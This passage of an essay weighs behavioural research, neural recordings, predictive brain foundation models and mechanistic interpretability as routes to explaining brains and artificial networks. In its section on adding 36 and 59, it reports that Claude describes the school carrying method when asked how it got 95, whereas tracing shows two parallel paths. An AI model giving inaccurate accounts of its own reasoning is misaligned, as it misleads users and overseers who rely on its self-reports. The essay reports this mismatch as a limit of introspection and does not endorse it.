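Krakauer and colleagues give four cases in which behavioural work made the neural results understandable. One concerns Parkinson's disease, which makes people move slowly. The disease destroys cells that supply dopamine, but this does not explain why a shortage of dopamine slows movement. Behavioural experiments suggested that patients have less implicit motivation to move fast, because they weigh effort and accuracy differently, and that they are not simply slowing down to stay accurate. Similar experiments in mice then found cells whose activity rises and falls with the vigour of movement, and suppressing those cells reduced vigour.

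Another case is learning to correct one's movements after a disturbance, such as a display that rotates the apparent direction of the hand. Marr himself at first believed that researchers could work out how people learn from their errors by examining the circuits of the cerebellum. Later behavioural experiments showed that several processes operate at once, including error correction, learning from reward and deliberate strategy, although the overall improvement can look like error correction alone. Changing the instructions or the feedback changes how much each process contributes.

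The research on sound localisation supports a weaker conclusion. Experiments on barn owls largely confirmed Jeffress's proposal about the delay between the ears, but gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and different circuitry. Analysing the task was useful for both animals, but researchers had to look inside the brain to find out which algorithm each one used.

The fourth case, on weakly electric fish, is a warning to behavioural scientists too, because researchers had carefully measured the wrong behaviour for understanding how the fish hunt. These fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field that they generate. Researchers had typically studied them by distorting the field across the whole body, which the fish treat as a signal from another fish, whereas prey distort it in one small spot. Researchers started using small, local distortions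 only after they had tracked fish catching prey in three dimensions and calculated what the fish's senses would register. They then discovered a filtering system in the hindbrain that handles the two kinds of signal differently.

Four cases chosen by supporters can't show how often this order works best. Krakauer helped run the Parkinson's study, and when the podcaster Jim Rutt brought it up in *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer conceded that the example was slightly self-serving. He also said that neuroscience has few good examples of the reverse, in which researchers start with neural tissue and work back to the algorithm.

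In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) describe several cases in which neural recordings pointed to an algorithm. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around, suggested a way of keeping track of position. Recordings from dopamine neurons helped researchers recognise that the brain uses temporal-difference learning, in which an animal learns from changes in its own predictions of reward. But computer scientists had already developed temporal-difference learning, partly from theories of how animals learn, so the recordings showed which known algorithm the brain resembled. Still, such cases make it hard to defend a fixed order of research, and Krakauer and colleagues themselves claim only that behavioural research should come first "for the most part".

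### The argument applied to artificial networks

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* makes a similar argument about artificial networks, but does not insist that behaviour come first. Interpretability researchers already use behaviour to score ablation and patching experiments, and the paper describes further uses. Behavioural studies can reveal abilities or failures that nobody had thought to explain. They can then record when these occur and when they break down, which an explanation of the mechanism has to account for. Behaviour can also help researchers choose between proposed mechanisms, because different algorithms may make different errors on unusual cases. A benchmark score is of little use for any of this, since it adds together the cases that a researcher needs to compare.

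The paper connects this to the philosopher William Bechtel's advice to look "down, around and up" when searching for a mechanism. To explain a heart, a physiologist looks down at the muscle and valves, around at how they are arranged and the order in which they act, and up at the body the heart pumps blood through. Someone who only looked down could list the parts accurately but wouldn't know why the valves open in one direction. Behavioural research contributes most to the upward look, because it shows what the whole system does and in what conditions.

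Some writers instead describe the history of interpretability as an escape from behavioural research. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) compare it with psychology's move away from behaviourism. Behaviourism was the dominant school in the 1950s, and held that stimuli and responses could fully explain human behaviour without reference to inner states. Behaviourists could not account for language learning, problem solving or working memory, and in the 1960s psychologists turned to mental representations and processes. Davies and Khakzar think that most deep learning research still makes the behaviourist assumption, and that interpretability could change the field in the same way.

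The analogy is a reasonable criticism of people who think that a model's outputs are all there is to study. But psychologists studied inner processes through behavioural experiments, such as Moyer and Landauer's on comparing digits, so the analogy misleads if it suggests that they made progress by giving such experiments up. Behaviourism was a theory about what an explanation needs, and someone can reject it and still rely heavily on behavioural evidence. Davies and Khakzar agree that behavioural and mechanistic explanations complement each other, so the dispute is smaller than the talk of revolution implies.

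### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contains a good test of what each kind of evidence can do. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. They found two parallel paths, one that produces a rough total and one that works out the last digit exactly, which together give 95. The model was neither recalling the answer from a memorised table of sums nor using the method children learn at school. Yet when someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the school method, including carrying the 1.

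In the school method, carrying the 1 turns 8 tens into 9. For the two paths, suppose for simplicity that, among numbers with the correct last digit, the model picks the one nearest to its rough total. The last digit is 5, so the rough total can be off by as much as four, anywhere from 91 to 99, and still lead to 95.

Someone might have been able to tell these procedures apart from outside, though not from the most obvious mistake. A person who forgets to carry the 1 answers 85, and so does a system whose rough total is too low by between 6 and 14. But a rough total that is too high by the same amount gives 105, which nobody gets by forgetting a carry. A researcher could also compare two sums with the same total, only one of which involves carrying.

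| Test | Carrying the 1 | Rough total and exact last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to 36 + 59 that end in 5 | Mainly 85 | 85 or 105 |
| 34 + 51 against 36 + 49 (both 85) | The second is harder, because it needs a carry | About equally hard, if accuracy depends only on the total |
| Wrong answers to 32 + 54 that end in 6 | 96, from an unnecessary carry | 76 or 96 |

These predictions follow from simple versions of the two procedures, and changing a detail can change a prediction. If the rough total came from the tens digits alone, it would be 80 for 34 + 51 but 70 for 36 + 49, so the second sum would be harder under either procedure. A model that adds two-digit numbers reliably will also make few errors, so a researcher might have to compare the probabilities it gives to 85 and 105, or use longer numbers. Anthropic's article gives no such error data, so it's unclear which pattern Claude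 would show.

Claude's description of how it does sums does not match how it actually does them. This is weak evidence against behavioural science, because asking a system how it did something is only one behavioural method, and not a very reliable one. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing them. Researchers might have found the mismatch from patterns in Claude's errors, without access to its internals.

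It would have been harder to learn from errors alone that two paths run side by side, or which parts of the network belong to each. Errors might also not be enough to distinguish Claude's method from others that researchers have found in language models. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes how Llama 3.1 8B adds by solving several small problems in parallel, each of which gives the remainder when the sum is divided by a particular number. For 36 + 59, the remainders are 1 after division by 2, 0 after division by 5 and 5 after division by 10. The numbers 85, 95 and 105 all fit, so other parts of the calculation have to determine the tens. If those parts went wrong, Llama could make the same mistakes as a system that estimates the rough total badly. It would also be hard to infer from wrong answers that a model represents numbers as positions on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring.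 Kantamneni and Tegmark found this in three mid-sized models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, and propose that the models add by manipulating those positions.

Studying a model's internals leaves gaps too. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what researchers see may be an artefact of the tools. A carrying process could therefore contribute to the answer without appearing in the trace, and the tests in the table would be one way to look for it. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, show how internal and behavioural evidence can support each other. They trained a very small network to add and found that it handles the digits in separate parallel streams. They also identified a rare kind of sum on which the network did badly, and could explain why.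 An account of a mechanism deserves more confidence if it predicts the system's failures as well as fitting its successes.

Researchers would also need to look upwards, in Bechtel's sense, to find out when a model uses its addition circuit. Anthropic's researchers studied sums hidden in ordinary text, such as those needed to work out a publication date. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* asked what would happen if the model had to learn from the prompt that a problem required arithmetic. A behavioural scientist could design that task without examining the model's internals, and it would give interpretability researchers something new to trace.

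### When nobody can define the task

Addition is a favourable example because everyone agrees what the right answer is. Whittington and Dorrell accept that understanding tasks and behaviour is essential, but argue that it narrows down the possible algorithms too little in much of what brains do. It works well for path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position or heading by adding up its own movements. For heading, the task fits in one line:

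$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \omega\,\Delta t$$

where $\theta$ is the direction the animal faces, $\omega$ is how fast it is turning and $\Delta t$ is a short interval of time. Any system that does this must store an angle and update it as the animal turns. Theorists proposed a ring of neurons with a patch of activity that moves around it, and researchers have found such a mechanism in flies. Artificial networks trained on path integration learn it as well.

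Nobody has a comparable equation for vision or language. Whittington and Dorrell point out that in vision researchers often don't know what the task is, let alone the algorithm. Many different procedures could account for what people can recognise and the mistakes they make.

Adding facts about neurons, such as that firing rates cannot be negative and that activity uses energy, would narrow the choice of representation. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities. Each could carry a mixture of both, but under these constraints the arrangement that uses the least energy gives each neuron one quantity. A recording from a single cell then becomes much easier to interpret.

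Looking at individual neurons can also show that networks giving the same correct answers use different methods. Whittington and Dorrell describe an artificial network that has to sort four points into two classes. No straight line can separate the classes using the first two coordinates, but a third coordinate separates them by some distance. The network solves the task whether that distance is large or small, but its method changes. When the distance is large, the network relies on the third coordinate and needs only two neurons. When the distance is small, it uses four neurons, one for each point.

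The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has a deeper worry about the concepts researchers use to describe behaviour. In Brain Inspired's *BI 084 György Buzsáki and David Poeppel*, a podcast debate, he argues that knowledge of brain mechanisms should be used to improve psychological concepts. Poeppel, one of Krakauer's co-authors, replies that psychologists already refine these concepts constantly, and that the concepts are just as valid a subject of study. If Buzsáki is right, a researcher who starts with "memory" or "attention" may spend years looking for a mechanism that fits the word but not how the brain works.

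These objections weaken the claim that behavioural analysis will usually supply the algorithm, but they do not show that starting with neurons works better for vision or language. Whittington and Dorrell say that their thesis is far from proven, and most of their support comes from research on navigation and the prefrontal cortex, where the tasks are easier to define. Researchers who study language models can choose small, exactly defined tasks, such as adding two numbers. But as in the electric fish research, the mechanism they find may not be the one the system uses in ordinary conditions.

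## The case for letting predictive models join the fields

In vision and language, researchers often cannot define the task well enough to work out a mechanism from it. Some think they can start without a definition or a theory. They would train one large model on data from many experiments, check that it predicts new data, and then use it to connect findings that specialists now study separately.

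In IBM's *The brain in the machine*, the Meta researcher Jean-Rémi King describes TRIBE v2, a model he helped build, as an attempt to overcome the fragmentation that comes from studying one variable at a time. Takuya Ito of IBM Research compares large models to a new imaging technology. This hope is more modest, because a microscope can be useful to a biologist without being an explanation. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars on brain foundation models, and Meta, Stanford University and the brain-implant company Neuralink all released or began building one in 2026.

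There is a biological reason to think one model might fit many brains. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* points out that much of what a brain does shows up in collective patterns across many neurons, and that similar patterns recur in different animals doing the same thing. A model can therefore learn something from one mouse that also applies to another. In April 2025, The Transmitter reports, researchers published a model trained on recordings from about 135,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. The mice had been watching action films, according to Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. The model could predict neural responses in new mice and to new kinds of stimulus.

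### How Brain-Score works

Brain-Score, the public leaderboard, applied the same idea to object recognition several years earlier. Its developers describe it in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019). To score an artificial network against neurons, researchers go through these steps:

1. They show images to monkeys and record from neurons in two visual areas, V4 and inferior temporal cortex. For each neuron and image, they average the response between 70 and 170 milliseconds.
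2. They run the same images through the artificial network and store the activations of one layer.
3. Using some of the images, they fit a regression that predicts each neuron's response from a weighted sum of those activations.
4. They apply the fitted weights to the remaining images and correlate the predicted responses with the real ones.
5. They divide each neuron's correlation by its noise ceiling, explained below, and take the median over neurons. They repeat this for every layer and keep the best result.

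In 2019 the overall Brain-Score was the average of four parts: one for each of two visual areas, one for the time at which neurons resolve an object's category, and one for behaviour. As *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) explains, the behavioural part measures whether a network succeeds and fails in the same pattern as people, so accuracy alone does not earn a high score. Brain-Score thus combines evidence from all three fields in one number, which can be calculated without a theory of recognition.

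Researchers need the noise ceiling because a neuron does not respond identically each time the same image appears. Even a perfect model of its typical response would not correlate perfectly with the recordings. One common way to estimate the highest possible correlation is to split the repeated trials into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two averages. If that correlation is $r$, then

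$$\text{noise ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

The fraction corrects for each half containing only half the trials. The square root is there because the model's predictions, unlike the second half of the recordings, contain no measurement noise.

If the two halves correlate at 0.6, the fraction is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75, and its square root gives a ceiling of about 0.87. A network whose predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.65 then scores 0.65/0.87, or 0.75. Squaring that gives 0.56, so the network accounts for 56 per cent of the variation that any model could account for. A researcher who forgets the square root and divides by 0.75 will report a score of 0.87 instead of 0.75. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that this confusion occurs in the literature.

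Maier and colleagues also found that existing methods underestimate the ceiling, each in different settings. One method treats every difference between trials as noise, including real differences between people or changes in one person's state. An underestimated ceiling makes a model look closer to complete than it is. If the true ceiling in the example were 0.95, the network's score would be 0.68, not 0.75.

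Even a correct ceiling doesn't explain why a network scores well. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) found that, as networks improved on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, they became worse at predicting responses in inferior temporal cortex. Some researchers had hoped that improving at the task would be enough to make networks better models of the brain. Training the networks to align their representations of objects with those of humans partly fixed the decline in prediction.

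The score also measures only how well the network predicts the brain, not the reverse. A network that uses both shape and background to recognise objects could perfectly predict a brain region that uses only shape, because the regression would give background no weight. Researchers at York University in Toronto tested for this by also predicting the networks' features from monkey neurons. WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026) reports that this worked much less well for many features. The recordings may have missed cells that carry those features, but UA.News' *Researchers find a discrepancy between AI and brain mechanisms* reports that the team found no such asymmetry when they compared one brain with another. The features that matched neurons better also predicted human behaviour better, so the reverse test could help researchers decide which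 parts of a network to study.

### Centaur: one model for 160 experiments

Centaur applies the approach to behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected data from 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, and rewrote each participant's session as text. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything earlier in the session. They left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained added weights, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. Training scored the model only on its predictions of the human choices, not on predictions of the instructions.

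Binz and colleagues scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person made. Lower scores are better, and an even guess between two options scores 0.69. They compared Centaur with Llama before the extra training and with models that cognitive scientists had designed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
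| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing among three options, after training on related tasks with two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a topic kept out of training | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

In the first row, Centaur's score means that it gave the choices people made a typical probability of 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. It beat those models in every experiment but one. The third row slightly overstates Centaur's advantage, because the specialised model had to use settings fitted to a two-option task. In the last row, Centaur clearly improved on Llama, but the score does not show how much of people's reasoning it captured. The problems came from a law-school admission test that normally offers five answers, and giving five answers equal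 probability scores 1.61.

Some of the other tests were more demanding. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play a gambling task on its own, using its earlier choices as input. It earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. The uncertainty in Centaur's predictions also explained more of the variation in people's response times than the uncertainty in the specialised models' predictions, although Centaur had trained only on choices.

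Centaur's activations predicted fMRI recordings of 94 people making choices in a learning task better than Llama's did, so training on behaviour alone had brought the model closer to the brain data. This is the result most relevant to joining the fields. In a second dataset, from five people reading sentences, the average gain in correlation was only 0.007, and its confidence interval nearly reached zero.

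### TRIBE v2: one model for film, speech and text

*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain activity instead of choices. The researchers pooled 1,118 hours of fMRI from 720 people who watched films, listened to stories or took part in similar studies. They trained the model on 25 of these people, four of whom supplied more than half of the training hours, and kept the other 695 for testing. Three existing AI models first turn the video, sound and text into features. TRIBE v2 then combines these to predict activity across the cortex and in several deeper structures.

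TRIBE v2 predicted held-out recordings better than a linear model that used the same features, so the gain came from how it combines them. Its accuracy kept rising as the training data grew, with no sign of levelling off. In the test group with the cleanest recordings, its predictions correlated with the group's average response at nearly 0.4, about twice the correlation for the median participant's own recording. The gap is less surprising given that one person's scan contains noise that a model's prediction does not.

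d'Ascoli and colleagues then ran classic experiments on the model, an approach they call *in silico* because it needs no participants. They presented pictures one at a time and compared the model's predicted responses to different categories. The regions known to respond to faces, places, bodies and written words stood out, much as they do in real scans. Language experiments gave similar agreement. With sentences about emotional and physical pain, for example, the model picked out two regions that the original study had also found.

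These experiments had known answers, so they are a sensible first check but a limited guide to what the model would do in a new experiment. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) lists three well-established findings that the original tests left out, including the map of the visual field in early visual cortex. TRIBE v2 might not reproduce this map because it uses video features averaged over space, which could remove information about where in the picture something appeared.

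Researchers can also use the model to form new hypotheses. Combining video, sound and text improved its predictions most around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, by up to 50 per cent compared with the best single source. This region may combine information from different senses. But it could also contain separate cells for sight and sound. Because fMRI averages over many cells, combining the sources would improve the predictions in that case too.

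Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls the model a "digital twin of human neural activity" and promotes it as a way to test theories without human subjects. The paper is more careful, and says the model is fundamentally limited because it treats the brain as a passive observer that never acts. In the IBM article, King and others accept that experiments must still confirm the model's predictions.

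### Does successful prediction explain anything?

Critics of Centaur say that it is not an attempt to explain behaviour at all. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a step towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". They contrast it with ACT-R and Soar, two programs that cognitive scientists have developed over decades to specify processes such as memory and learning. Theories of that kind rule out some patterns of behaviour, such as people remembering events better as more time passes, or remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could reproduce data showing these patterns as easily as real human data, since it would fit almost anything with some statistical regularity.

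Binz and colleagues have a partial answer. In a set of economic games, Centaur correctly predicted people's choices 64 per cent of the time but an artificial player's only 35 per cent of the time, so the finished model does not fit all behaviour equally well. Orr and colleagues' point still holds if it is about the method. Nothing in the design would prevent someone from training the same Llama model on invented people whose memories improve with age, because Centaur learned from its data which behaviour to rule out.

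Their complaint that the model has 7,000 times as many parameters as there are choices in the data is weaker. Binz and colleagues adjusted only about 105 million of those parameters, roughly ten for each choice, and tested the model on people who were not in its training data. That still leaves a lot of freedom to fit the data, but simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the model's performance.

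A more damaging problem would be a model that predicts accurately for the wrong reason. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) reports that other researchers found that Centaur's predictions often diverged from human behaviour in well-known experiments. In some cases, Centaur also remained accurate without any information about the task, by relying on regularities in the sequence of choices. If someone tends to repeat a choice, an observer can predict their choices fairly well without knowing what the choices are for. New participants have the same habits, so testing on them would not reveal the shortcut.

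Serre and Pavlick compare such models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions accurately from a false theory. They also describe an experiment on a system whose mechanism the researchers already knew. Models trained on orbits generated from Newton's laws predicted orbits very well but had not learned the laws, and they failed at related problems in physics.

The Transmitter's essay *Trading places*, which is just as wary of methods for finding circuits, describes a view in which a causal explanation is a prediction that still holds after an intervention. For example, the Parkinson's drug L-DOPA raises dopamine levels and causes headaches, so both can be signs of improvement. Once patients take a painkiller, headaches stop being a sign of improvement, but dopamine levels remain one. Prediction and explanation are therefore compatible, but a model trained only on patients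 who hadn't taken a painkiller could rely on either sign and get the same score.

### Opening and simplifying the models

Defenders of predictive models can reply that a predictive model need not be the final explanation. Binz and colleagues give a good example from an experiment in which people chose between two products using ratings from four experts of varying reliability. The researchers prompted DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason in steps, to describe how people decided. In its description, people choose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

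The researchers turned this into a formula and measured its fit with the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so people's choices contained a good deal of structure that the formula had missed. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the formula did not. In every case, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert liked it. When the researchers changed the formula to weigh the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability together, instead of using reliability only to break ties, it scored 71.7.

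That formula is short enough for anyone to read and fits as well as a model with 70 billion weights, so improving prediction does not have to make a model harder to understand. It's less clear that the example supports starting without a theory. Psychologists already knew both rules well, and it was people who noticed the pattern in the missed choices. They used Centaur to see how much was left to explain and where to look. The dataset was also small, with fewer than 100 participants, and the task was simple enough that a short formula could plausibly describe people's choices.

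Researchers can also get hypotheses about the brain by examining the internal parts of a large model. Serre and Pavlick describe language models in which adding one direction to the activations for "good" produces "bad", and adding another produces the Spanish "bueno". If human concepts are arranged similarly, the difference between the activity patterns for a word and its opposite should be roughly the same for many pairs, which neuroscientists could check with brain recordings. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) wants researchers to treat AI models somewhat as biologists treat fruit flies or mice, by disturbing and modifying them to test ideas. Others have begun to shrink models of visual cortex until they can study each part.

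Researchers can also build a model from what they know about a circuit. *Computational model discovers new types of neurons hidden in decade-old dataset* (Hodžić) describes a simulation of a loop between the cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions. The researchers did not train the model on neural recordings. As it learned to sort dot patterns, one group of its neurons kept predicting the wrong answer and grew stronger. The researchers then went back to recordings from monkeys that had learned the same task years earlier, and found neurons that did the same. This is one success among an unknown number of attempts, but the model predicted something nobody had looked for, and the researchers already understood its parts.

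### The body, and a test that could settle the dispute

In November 2026 the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated the issue in *The Journal of Neuroscience*. The Transmitter reported that they discussed whether AI models that successfully predict brain activity will help explain how the brain works, and whether understanding the brain requires a model of the body.

The second question matters because an animal's movements change what it senses next. When a mouse turns its head, the image on its retina changes, and the neural activity that follows depends partly on its attention and the state of its body. According to The Transmitter's essay on why neural foundation models work, a model might learn all this from enough neural and behavioural data, but the amount needed would probably be impractical. Some researchers are therefore building models of the whole loop between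 brain, body and surroundings. Leaving out the body matters little for TRIBE v2, which predicts the responses of people lying still in a scanner, but it would matter much more in a model of how an animal explores or hunts.

More tests on undisturbed brains are unlikely to answer the first question, however accurate the models become. *Evaluating Foundation Models for the Brain* argues that standard benchmarks put too much weight on conditions like those in the training data, and proposes testing models on conditions that are progressively less like them. The most informative test would use an intervention that the training data did not contain.

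Suppose cells A and B in a mouse always fire together. A might drive B, or a third cell might drive both. A model trained on ordinary recordings can use A to predict B in either case, but silencing A with light should stop B from firing only if A drives B. Researchers could publish a model's predictions for many such interventions before carrying them out, then compare its accuracy with that of a rule that treats every correlation as a cause. For Centaur, an equivalent test would change the instructions halfway through an experiment, for instance so that points become losses. People should reverse their preferences, but a model that relies on their past choices would keep predicting the old ones.

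Researchers could not run the test on brain damage with TRIBE v2 in its present form, because it predicts each region's activity from the film or speech without passing signals between predicted regions. Deleting its output for the face area would leave its predictions for the rest of the brain unchanged, whereas damage to a real region can alter activity in the regions it sends signals to. A model that passed the test repeatedly would have captured some of the brain's causal structure, but it might still be too complicated for anyone to follow. Researchers would then have to find a simpler model that also passes.

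## The case for keeping the fields separate

Every proposal so far would have specialists spend time on another field's data, methods or standards. A researcher who could be tracing a circuit would read about monkey cortex instead, and might adopt a theory that doesn't fit language models. A critic can accept that brains and artificial networks have a lot in common and still think this is a bad use of time.

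### Reading a network from the bottom up

Some interpretability researchers think they already have all the evidence they need to explain a neural network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah, one of the field's pioneers, compares the work to reverse engineering a computer program. A compiler turns readable code into a long string of numbers for a machine to run, and a reverse engineer works back from those numbers to the program's variables and steps. In Olah's analogy, a network's weights are the compiled program and its architecture is the machine that runs it. On this view, someone who has both should be able to work out what the network does without a theory of another system, such as the brain.

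An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, describes a method in which researchers begin with features, weights and small circuits, and study them "without an a priori theory". The hope in *Zoom In*, an introduction to circuits, is that with enough effort researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. They have good reason to be wary of starting from a theory. Vilas and colleagues acknowledge that theory-led studies have sometimes misled researchers, because a different mechanism could have produced the same observations.

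Artificial networks can also be much smaller than the brain regions they resemble. According to *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, the first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, have only about 1,000 distinct ones. Such networks reuse the same weights at every position in the image, so a researcher who understands an edge detector in one corner understands all its copies. At an hour per neuron, one person could study InceptionV1's early layers in about half a working year, but would need 75,000 years for the human visual area.

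Vilas and colleagues reply that brain-mapping efforts such as the Human Connectome Project also started from the parts and explained far less about mental abilities than people expected.

This comparison is not entirely fair to Olah. The Human Connectome Project used brain scans, which show bundles of fibres rather than connections between individual cells, so it never produced a complete map. Even a complete map would leave out how strong each connection is, as *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out, whereas researchers can read both the connections and their strengths directly from an artificial network. The brain maps may have disappointed people because they lacked the most important information.

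Still, complete information about a system does not always make its behaviour easy to predict. A reader commenting on *Zoom In* gave Conway's Game of Life as an example. Each square of a grid is alive or dead. A living square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. Anyone can predict what one square will do next. But from a random starting position, the only obvious way to tell whether that square will be alive after a million steps is to run them all.

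People have learned a lot about the Game of Life by finding larger patterns in it, such as the glider, a group of five living squares that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Bottom-up research can find such patterns, but the rule for a single square doesn't show which ones to look for.

Interpretability researchers have the same difficulty choosing their units. Some expected to find meaning in single neurons, and later moved to directions in the activity of many neurons. Each choice implied a theory about how networks store information. Automated methods don't avoid the problem, because someone has to decide which units they search.

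What a neuron appears to respond to can also depend on the choice of data. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an example from BERT, an early language model. Researchers collected the sentences that activated one neuron most strongly and saw a convincing pattern. In a different collection of texts, the pattern disappeared and the neuron responded most to another kind of sentence.

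Researchers also tend to start with small networks and simple tasks, and assume their methods will work on larger ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott report mixed results from a 2023 attempt on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Finding a group of components involved in one task took months, and those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Olah's argument therefore gives researchers a good reason to look at a network's parts before trusting a borrowed theory, but it doesn't show that they can do without theories.

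### Is interpretability already a kind of neuroscience?

Borrowing would be even harder to avoid if interpretability's basic ideas came from neuroscience. Researchers have argued on an online forum about whether interpretability already has a paradigm, Thomas Kuhn's word for the concepts, methods and standards that members of a science share. One view is that it does, and that the paradigm comes from computational neuroscience. Researchers in both fields say that networks represent things, and that many neurons can represent one thing jointly. They look for the inputs that excite a neuron most, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with cats in 1959. They have also published similar discoveries. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in 2005, and machine-learning researchers reported a "Donald Trump neuron" in 2021.

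A participant with a neuroscience background was less impressed by the parallels between neuroscience and interpretability. The participant argued that many of the shared ideas are hard to assign to one field because they date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when research on brains, minds and machines overlapped more. Nearly every science involves switching something off to see what changes, and interpretability researchers would surely have thought of it themselves. Other parallels are more specific, such as compressing the activity of many neurons into a few dimensions and looking for cycles in it. The participant agreed that computational neuroscience is the best candidate if the paradigm has to come from outside machine learning, but thought the other candidates were weak.

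Interpretability also has roots in more than one field. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) names both physics and neuroscience among the fields that interpretability draws on. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a dispute among interpretability researchers themselves. Mechanistic interpretability began with vision models, while researchers in natural language processing, mostly unaware of that work, developed their own ways of interpreting language models. They later complained that the mechanistic researchers overlooked their history and established practices. To avoid repeating old work, an interpretability researcher might do better to start with the language-processing literature than with neuroscience.

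It is also unclear how much a neuroscience background helps in practice. Someone with that training probably already knows that a decoder can find information the brain doesn't use, and will be cautious about probes. But a machine-learning researcher can learn this from a review article. Listing parallels between the fields doesn't show whether the training helps. Showing that would require comparing the work of interpretability researchers who have it with the work of those who don't.

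### Repairing a chatbot and understanding a brain

Neuroscientists want to understand the brain and help treat its disorders. Many interpretability researchers want to make AI safer and correct its mistakes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers it overwhelmingly important to understand how AI models work, largely because he thinks many of their risks come from their opacity.

Suppose a chatbot says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. An engineer needs a change that corrects this without causing other errors. She doesn't need to know whether people compare decimals the same way, and if training the model on more examples solves the problem, she may not need to know what caused it. Children learning decimals make similar mistakes, so a psychologist might want to know whether the cause is the same, and a repair that works on one chatbot would do little to answer that.

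de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, compare how researchers in nine disciplines try to understand things, and find a standard in engineering that is arguably unique to it. They call it "redesign utility". A good explanation of a fault should help an engineer change the design so that the fault does not happen again. Neuroscientists can't redesign a brain, so they have less use for this standard.

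*From Observation to Insight* (2026) argues that interpretability research is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". If a network predicts the planets' orbits without having learned Newton's laws, a perfect account of the network will not contain those laws. Similarly, a neuroscientist could have a perfect account of a language model and learn nothing about the brain from it. The paper proposes encouraging models to learn real mechanisms during training, instead of hoping to find them afterwards.

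But people with different aims often work in the same field. De Regt and colleagues describe how engineers investigate accidents. To improve safety, engineers do best with a model of the whole system and its many interactions. To decide who is to blame, they use a single chain of causes, which is easier to follow. The two purposes need different explanations of the same accident, but that is no reason to split the study of accidents into separate fields.

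The contrast between repair and knowledge is also too sharp. The philosopher Carl Craver argues in *Explaining the Brain* that good explanations in neuroscience describe mechanisms. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, part of the reason is that neuroscientists usually want explanations that will help them control the brain. A surgeon deciding which tissue to remove to stop seizures needs to know what the change will fix and what else it will damage, much as the engineer with the chatbot does. De Regt and colleagues find causal explanation in every discipline they compare except mathematics. Neuroscientists and engineers could therefore share standards for testing causal claims, even when they want different amounts of detail.

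Different aims justify different priorities. A company about to release a model needs to know about that particular model, and it can't wait years for experiments on monkeys. It can also retrain or withdraw a faulty model even if nobody understands it, an option that a doctor treating a patient doesn't have.

### Mathematics and top-down methods as partners

Even if interpretability researchers need help, neuroscientists may not be the best people to ask. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a closer partnership with researchers who study training mathematically. In its simplest form, each step of training changes the weights by the rule

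$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

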